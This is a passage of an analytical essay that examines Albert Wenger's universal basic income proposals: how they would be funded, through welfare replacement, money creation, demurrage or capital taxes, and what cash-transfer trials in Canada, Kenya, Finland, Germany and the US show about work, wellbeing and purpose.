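A 2019 review by the economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, quoted by Dynan and colleagues, concluded that a UBI would send a much larger share of transfers than the current US system does to households with no children, elderly people or disabled people, and "much more to middle-income rather than poor households". Dynan and colleagues infer that a UBI requires lower payments to current beneficiaries, a very large increase in spending, or both.

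How much this counts against Wenger depends on which of his plans is considered. In the 2019 speech he proposed abolishing food stamps and TANF, the main cash benefit for poor families, and modifying Social Security, to save about $500 billion in all. Food stamps and TANF cost the federal government well under $100 billion at the time, so most of the savings would have to come from Social Security. Taking $400 billion out of Social Security would have cut it by about 40 per cent. The average retirement benefit is now more than $22,500 a year, going by Dynan and colleagues' comparison with their $15,000 payment. A pensioner on $22,500 would lose $9,000 and receive $12,000, but a 35 per cent tax on the remaining $13,500 of pension would take more than the $3,000 gain. Most poor families of working age would gain, because $12,000 for each adult is far more than they get from food stamps.

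In the book excerpt, Wenger still has to find $2 trillion after the carbon tax. He observes that Social Security and the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid cost about $1 trillion each, so "in the extreme" the government could pay for a UBI by reallocating money from existing programmes. The same pensioner would then lose $22,500 and public health insurance in return for $12,000, and Schneider's charge would be entirely fair. Wenger doesn't recommend this option and expects a mix of budget changes, taxes and monetary reform, but it shows how much the meaning of "replacing welfare" depends on which programmes are replaced.

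### Paying people with new money

Wenger's most unusual proposal is to pay for some or all of the UBI with newly created money. In *Basic Income*, an undated Continuations post on cryptocurrency, he wrote that rearranging existing budgets was too narrow an approach and that he was now convinced "the right way" to fund it was to change how money is created.

Commercial banks create most new money by lending. When a bank grants a $200,000 mortgage, it credits $200,000 to an account, and the money supply grows by that amount. Wenger argues that banks direct too much of this money to people who are already wealthy, for second homes and financial speculation, and too little to small businesses. Under full reserve banking, banks would have to hold all deposits at the central bank, so they could no longer create money by lending. The central bank could then create the money the economy needs and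 pay it to everyone in equal amounts. Wenger would leave lending to online marketplaces that match savers with borrowers, and names Lending Club and Funding Circle, both of which his firm once invested in.

In the speech he said that M2, a measure of the money supply that covers cash, bank deposits and similar savings, had grown by about $500 billion a year since 2008 without causing inflation. The book excerpt gives $1 trillion a year, but the lower figure is closer to the recorded growth. If the central bank had issued that $500 billion to the public and the banks had issued none, the money supply would have grown by the same amount, so there is little reason to expect more inflation. This part of the proposal is sound, though borrowers might find loans harder to get. But shared equally, the money comes to only about $125 a month for each person.

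Wenger thought new money could fund more than this, and potentially the whole UBI. He argued that this need not lead to runaway inflation because the government would fix the amount in advance, technology pushes prices down, and demurrage, a charge on holding money, could take some of the new money out of circulation.

The claim about technology can be checked with the standard equation for money and prices:

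MV = PY

M is the amount of money, V is how often each dollar is spent in a year, P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods and services. If V stays the same, prices hold steady only when output grows as fast as the amount of money. M2 was about $15 trillion in 2019, so creating $3.3 trillion would have increased it by 22 per cent in a year. To keep prices steady, technology would have had to raise output by 22 per cent too. In recent decades the US economy has usually grown by 2 or 3 per cent a year, including the benefits of technology.

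The pandemic soon provided a rough test. M2 rose 40 per cent, from about $15.4 trillion in early 2020 to $21.7 trillion two years later, and some of the new money reached households as government cheques. Annual inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022, and by the end of 2023 prices were about 19 per cent higher than at the start of 2020. Pandemic supply disruptions and the rise in energy prices caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine contributed, but the new money looks like a large part of the explanation, and steady progress in computing did not prevent the inflation. Funding the whole UBI with new money would have meant expanding the money supply every year at about the pace of those two years.

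The remaining option is demurrage, negative interest that the central bank would charge on bank deposits above a certain amount. Wenger borrows an analogy from the German group Mein Grundeinkommen, in which basic income is rain and demurrage is evaporation. To create $3.3 trillion in 2019 while letting the money supply grow by only $500 billion, the central bank would have had to withdraw $2.8 trillion, or 19 per cent of M2. At that rate, demurrage is a very large tax on savings accounts. Most people would move their savings into shares, property or foreign currency, leaving the central bank fewer deposits to charge. People would also spend their dollars faster, which raises the velocity of money (V) and pushes prices up again.

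Wenger's historical example is the Austrian town of Wörgl, which in 1932 began issuing notes that lost 1 per cent of their value each month unless the holder paid for a stamp. The national central bank stopped the scheme the following year. The notes circulated quickly, as the town wanted during a depression, but the scheme was tiny and paid for public works, so it provides little evidence about whether a country could fund a permanent income this way.

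Wenger hoped that cryptocurrency, which he preferred to call "programmable money", would make demurrage easier to collect, and that it might support a global basic income outside the control of any state. Software could deduct the charge, but it couldn't make people hold a currency whose balances shrink when they could hold one whose balances don't. People usually accept a currency like that because they need it to pay their taxes, and they wouldn't have that reason if no state stood behind it.

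### Taxing capital or owning it

In October 2026 Wenger wrote on Continuations that taxation and social safety systems would not survive the coming transition and must be "remade entirely". He gave no new figures for a UBI. Others published more detailed proposals that year. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho separate how a state raises the money from how it hands it out, which is a useful way to sort these proposals.

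On the second point, Google DeepMind's researchers come close to Wenger. Their paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies for an economy with AGI and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, alongside targeted industrial policy. An essay of the same title by Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluates eleven. Multiple software agents produced the DeepMind paper's ranking, so it is better evidence of how the arguments compare than of what the policies would do. Under a negative income tax, the government would pay out only net amounts, and the $3.5 trillion that alarms critics would never appear in a budget. This gives it a political advantage over a UBI.

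The 2026 proposals differ more from Wenger's on how to raise the money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the traditional tax base will erode as AI reduces labour's share of income. According to Dynan and colleagues, they propose to fund a UBI from consumption taxes, which are also on Wenger's list in the form of VAT. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do all essential work, the scarcest factor will be the physical capital it runs on, such as computers and robots, and the owners of that capital will receive nearly all income. They conclude that only policies aimed at this income can lastingly reduce inequality. One is a UBI that is funded by taxing capital income and rises with it. Another is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the assets. They point out that, for inequality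 within a country, it makes no difference whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI. Wenger's sums are for the United States, where many of the owners live, and a country that rents its AI from abroad would have far less to tax.

Wenger's flat tax covers capital gains as well as wages, but people normally owe tax on capital gains only when they sell, and their heirs can escape tax on gains made before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues therefore assume that the effective tax rate on gains is a third of the ordinary rate. On that assumption, Wenger's 35 per cent tax would have an effective rate of less than 12 per cent on gains. In one of their scenarios, AI speeds up growth and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49 per cent of GDP than it would be without AI. It would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP if wealthy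 workers had shared in the extra income, because the government taxes labour more heavily than capital.

The heads of AI companies now also suggest taxing capital. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that governments could finance a UBI "through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". Amodei proposes this only if job losses are large and permanent, so his is the compensation argument that Wenger rejects. OpenAI has called for higher taxes on corporations and capital gains and for a tax on automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. Someone would have to decide what counts as automated labour. Dynan and colleagues see a similar difficulty in taxing only AI firms, because the government would first have to define an AI firm.

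Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has moved further from cash. Knight reports that in May 2026 he said fixed payments alone would not be enough, and favoured giving citizens a stake in AI through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power. Wenger named public ownership as an option but left it out of his model of an AGI economy. Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why it might work better than a tax. First, a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling off the public's shares would meet more political and legal obstacles. Second, people may regard dividends as their own income rather than a handout. Third, companies that work hard to avoid tax do so to pay their shareholders more, and those shareholders would now include the public.

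The first of these matters most for Wenger, because a basic income that depends on an annual budget is weakest when workers have lost their bargaining power. But ownership is a slow way to replace taxes. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would need about $86 trillion to cover his payments at today's population, more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2025. A fund that held a tenth of those companies could pay each American perhaps $70 a month. The government would also have to buy the shares with borrowed money or new taxes, or take them from firms in place of tax. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases, or passing a law that triggers purchases if capital's share of income rises above a set level. They worry that if policymakers wait for proof that the gains are going to owners, the owners may be strong enough to block the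 change.

One option that Dynan and colleagues describe is to put each person's stake in an account that they can't sell or borrow against and must turn into a pension in old age. This would spread wealth, but a 30-year-old who wanted to leave a bad boss couldn't use it to pay the rent. To provide economic freedom in Wenger's sense, the fund has to pay out cash every month, which makes it another way of financing a UBI.

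## What cash experiments show about work and purpose

A country could afford a basic income and still regret it if people responded by giving up useful work. Wenger has wanted to test this since at least June 2014, when he published *A Basic Income Experiment I Would Like to See (Detroit)* on Continuations. He suggested that Detroit recruit up to 1,000 people to one of its destitute areas and pay each about $400 a month. He put the cost at $6 million a year and thought people like himself would donate it.

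Wenger wanted to test whether a payment well below the usual proposals could let local activity flourish. Detroit suited him because it was demolishing houses or auctioning them for a few thousand dollars. Three or four people sharing a house could easily cover the utility bills, which many Detroit households could not afford. The city would also supply cheap internet access and relax its rules so residents could farm, run small schools or drive each other around. He wanted to screen the recruits for a mix of skills, and compared the project to a colony.

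Such a colony could have shown that the whole package worked without showing whether the cash made the difference. If the area had thrived, the cause might have been the money, the light regulation or the choice of residents, and Wenger proposed no comparison group. But his plan had one advantage over most later trials, because the recipients would have been neighbours who could hire and help each other.

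### Hudson

Wenger later helped pay for a basic income experiment in Hudson, a city of about 6,000 people north of New York. The Spark of Hudson, which he founded with his wife, Susan Danziger, gave half of the first $600,000, and Andrew Yang's organisation Humanity Forward gave the other half, according to the two organisations' 2020 press release, *New Universal Basic Income Pilot Program Set to Launch in Hudson, N.Y*. WAMC's *It's Basic* (2024) names Danziger's Eutopia Foundation as the funder of the enlarged programme.

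The pilot, HudsonUP, pays $500 a month for five years to 128 adults with incomes below the local median. A weighted lottery chose them in three groups, which started in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot*, Hamilton, deCamara and Ford (2026) report that employment in the first group rose from 33 per cent in January 2021 to 85.7 per cent in the summer of 2023, then settled in the mid-60s. But only seven members of that group answered the summer 2023 survey, six of whom had jobs. In the third group, employment fell from 85.7 per cent to the mid-50s.

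HudsonUP has no comparison group, and the first survey took place during the pandemic, when many people were out of work anyway. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute any change to the programme. They still say the results debunk the fear that cash discourages work, but data like these cannot debunk it.

The interviews are more useful. One participant, whose hotel had laid off all its staff, could take time to find the right job. A self-employed mother took six months off after giving birth. These are small examples of Wenger's walk-away option, but $500 a month provided little security. In the summer of 2025, more than 60 per cent of respondents in every group still could not cover a $400 emergency.

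### What Wenger claims for the trials

In his 2019 NYU speech, *Universal Basic Income*, Wenger said that evidence from trials "easily dismissed" the fears that people would spend the money on drugs and that there would be "an immediate collapse in the supply of labor". In a book excerpt on Continuations, he wrote that people in Canada's Mincome experiment had "somewhat reduced their working hours" without causing a dramatic labour shortage, and left himself a note to find a citation.

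Wenger wants the job loop to shrink, so he would welcome some fall in paid work. His case depends on how large the fall is and what people do with the time. Besides Mincome, he cited a study in Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly and casino payments to Native Americans. Trials in Finland, Germany and the United States provide further evidence. The research group OpenResearch ran the US trial.

| Trial | Recipients and payment | Comparison group | Paid work | Wellbeing |
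|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mincome, Canada, 1970s | Families in Winnipeg, and anyone eligible by income in Dauphin, a town of about 10,000. For three years, about C$3,800 a year or more for a family of four with no other income, less as earnings rose | Other Manitoba households | Winnipeg: hours down 1 per cent for men, 3 for wives, 5 for single women. Dauphin: participation down 11.3 points | Hospital admissions in Dauphin down 8.5 per cent |
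| GiveDirectly, Kenya | More than 20,000 people in 195 villages. About $22.50 a month per adult for 2 or 12 years, or about $500 at once | 100 villages | No fall in total work; a shift from wages to self-employment | Less hunger and depression |
| Casino payments, North Carolina, from 1996 | Every adult in the Eastern Band of Cherokee, about $4,000 a year, with no end date | Non-Native families nearby, in a study of 1,420 children | No change in parents' participation | Fewer behavioural problems in children who left poverty |
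| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people, €560 a month for two years | About 173,000 people on ordinary benefits | Little or no effect on employment | Life satisfaction 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 |
| OpenResearch, United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes, $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | Participation down 3.9 points; hours down 1–2 a week | Higher in the first year only |
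| German pilot, 2021–24 | 107 people living alone, €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 people | Employment unchanged; hours down 1.3 a week, not statistically significant | Higher, including 18 months after the payments ended |

Mincome gives Wenger less support than he supposed. The small reductions in hours come from Winnipeg, where the recipients were chosen by lottery and scattered across a large city. In Dauphin, where the whole town could apply, Calnitsky and Latner (2017) found that labour market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points. They attribute nearly a third of the fall to community effects, since people may find it easier to stop working when their neighbours can too. The total fall was about twice the drop in the US employment rate after the 2008 financial crisis, though it was not a collapse.

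The Kenyan villagers worked as much as before, but more of them worked for themselves. Wenger's description of UBI as seed money fits them well, because a small sum can stock a shop in a poor village. It fits Americans less well. Recipients in OpenResearch's trial became more interested in starting a business, but there was no significant increase in the number who did.

The evidence on drugs mostly supports Wenger. The economists David Evans and Anna Popova reviewed cash programmes in developing countries and found that the payments did not generally raise spending on alcohol or tobacco. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that more than half of the extra spending in the OpenResearch trial went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. But the Cherokee tribe made its payments in large instalments, and the epidemiologist Tim Bruckner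 and colleagues found more accidental deaths than expected in the months when the money arrived. Monthly payments would probably reduce that danger.

### The American and German results

The United States has run so many cash pilots that both supporters and critics of basic income can find support in them. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in the American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. Across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the share of people with jobs rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points as a result of the payments. But this average is weak evidence, because it counts tiny pilots as much as large ones and only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for such payments,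 concludes that cash strengthens employment, but it mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts.

OpenResearch's trial is much more informative. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied people aged 21 to 40 whose households had an average income of about $29,900. Almost all of them answered the final survey. In the 2025 revision, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, and recipients and their partners cut their hours by about the same amount. For every dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by 29 cents.

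The trial began during the pandemic, and employment then rose in both groups, from 58 to 72 per cent among recipients and from 59 to 74 per cent in the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. The payment slowed recipients' return to work a little, but they did not leave work in large numbers.

The German pilot's results are consistent with the American ones, although Frankfurt School (2025) announced them with the words "People do not work less". *Basic income and labor supply*, by Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), found that recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, which is within the American range. The trial had only 107 recipients, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3.3 hours to a rise of 0.6. The estimated effect on employment was almost zero, but its margin of error was about 5 percentage points either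 way, so the trial cannot rule out a fall as large as the American one of 3.9 points.

The two groups also differed in their employment at the start. Most of the Germans had jobs and could work less by going part-time, while many of the Americans were looking for work and could take longer to find it. Payments lengthened their average time without a job by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months.

Neither trial found much sign of the bargaining power that Wenger expects from basic income. He compared basic income to the trade unions of the industrial age in Basic Income Pilot Project's *We need to stop competing with machines and start complementing them* (2020), an interview with the German pilot's team a month after it opened applications. The interview is his clearest link with Mein Grundeinkommen, which financed the pilot mainly from small donations.

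The German recipients did not change jobs more often than the comparison group, and they applied for fewer jobs. On average, they said a pay cut of 10.6 per cent would make them quit, compared with 10.8 per cent in the comparison group. The American trial found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and ruled out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour.

These results don't refute Wenger's argument about the walk-away option, because an employer has no reason to raise wages when only one applicant in thousands receives the payment. Dauphin is a better test. In a separate study of the town's employers, Calnitsky found that wages rose relative to those elsewhere, as Wenger would predict. One small town in the 1970s is weak evidence, but it suggests that workers may gain bargaining power only when most of them have the payment.

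The German and American results conflict more sharply on wellbeing. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that the German payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 62nd percentile. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and the sense of purpose in life by 0.25. About nine-tenths of the overall gain remained after the payments stopped. The American researchers found that early gains disappeared after the first year, and they could rule out an average improvement in mental health of even 0.03 standard deviations.

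This is surprising, because the American recipients were poorer and should have gained more from the money. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that household size explains much of the difference. A German recipient lived alone and controlled the whole €1,200, while an average of three people shared the American payment. They add that Germany has near-universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. Two trials can't separate these explanations, but if household size is the reason, that would favour Wenger's plan, which pays each adult, so a couple would get $2,000 a month instead of sharing $1,000.

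Neither group used its free time quite as Wenger hopes. The Americans spent it mainly on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare or self-improvement. The Germans slept more and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Wenger would count friendship as a good use of attention, but there is little sign so far of a larger knowledge loop.

### When everyone is paid

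A trial compares people who receive money with people who don't, so it can't show what happens when everyone receives it. An extra $500 a month for 128 people gave landlords in Hudson no reason to raise rents, but they might raise them if all their tenants received the money. In another GiveDirectly study in Kenya, the economist Dennis Egger and colleagues found that very large transfers raised local prices by only about 0.1 per cent. But that money came from abroad, and traders could bring in more goods, whereas a city with a housing shortage can't add flats so easily. In *Basic income research is a collective endeavour*, on the Basic Income Pilot Project's website, the German team says that evidence on the wider effects on society is still missing.

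Donors paid for most of these trials, and nobody's taxes rose. The trials therefore show how people behave when they have more money, but not how they behave when they also keep less of each dollar they earn, as many would under Wenger's 35 per cent flat tax. Keeping less may have discouraged work in Dauphin, where families lost 50 cents of the payment for each dollar they earned and the fall in work was large. In Finland, recipients could keep the payment when they took a job, which made work pay much better than under ordinary benefits. Employment still hardly changed, which suggests that how much people keep may matter less.

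Most of the payments were also temporary, which could bias the results either way. Few people will abandon a career for three years of income, so a permanent payment might reduce work more. But a temporary payment gives people a reason to take time off while it lasts. In Germany the shift to part-time work was largest in the middle of the trial and smaller near the end, perhaps because recipients were preparing to live without the money.

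Permanent payments exist, but they are much smaller than the $12,000 a year Wenger proposes. The Cherokee payments are one example, and another is Alaska's oil fund dividend, which paid every resident about $1,600 in 2019. Research cited by Bernhard and colleagues found that the dividend did not change overall employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Attitudes to work might also change slowly over a generation, and an article published by BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, argues that experiments are poorly suited to detecting this.

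All these trials took place in economies where jobs were available. People who cut their hours could usually increase them again, and those who took time to search for work could expect to find it. If AI removed most paid work, recipients would no longer be choosing between a job and free time. The trials can't show how people would live then, or whether they would find the same payment liberating.

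### Purpose without necessary work

Wenger accepts that the available evidence does not readily answer the objection that people who don't need to work for a living will lose their sense of purpose. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, makes a related argument that is more about security than about feelings. Bryson says that employment binds a community together because it makes people depend on each other. For example, a restaurant owner needs the cook and the cook needs the wage, so each has somebody who would miss them, which makes them both safer.

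A basic income could weaken these ties by giving people less reason to find a place in the economy. Bryson argues that they would then be expendable, at least to a tyrant, who could stop the payments if money ran short. She would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce good working conditions, so that more people have money to hire each other. She also suspects that some technologists favour basic income because they think most people's efforts are worthless. That is a poor description of Wenger, who wants to free people's time because he values what they could do with it.

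In the NYU speech, Wenger used history to answer the objection about purpose. He said that people in antiquity or the Middle Ages would have found it absurd to look for purpose in a job, and would have named religion, good standing in the community, or philosophy instead. He blames the modern view on two centuries of telling children that their purpose is to succeed at work, and on schools designed for the Industrial Age.

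This shows that people can find purpose outside a job, but it doesn't show that they can find it when nobody needs them. Most medieval people worked hard to stay alive, whatever they thought life was for, and slaves did much of the work that gave Greek philosophers their leisure. Good standing in a village came from duties that neighbours relied on, which is close to what Bryson values in employment. If it took two centuries for people to link purpose to jobs, those who lose their work at 50 may not be able to separate the two.

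The nearest historical case is discouraging. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed only about half as many library books as before. But they were also desperately poor, and Wenger could fairly answer that a basic income would have removed that part of their misery.

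The German trial offers more hopeful evidence, since recipients reported a greater sense of purpose than the comparison group. But they mostly kept their jobs, and Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to the improvement. The result suggests that unconditional money does not reduce people's sense of purpose if they continue to work, but it doesn't show what happens to those who stop.

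Wenger gave a better answer to Bryson in his interview with the German pilot. He said the most important work is often unpaid, such as caring for children, parents or friends. A child depends on a parent at least as much as a restaurant depends on its cook, so a basic income could support the ties Bryson wants to protect. But her political worry remains, because caring for a parent makes someone indispensable to the parent, but not to a government that controls the payments. The higher minimum wage Bryson prefers would not solve this either, because it protects people only while employers need them.
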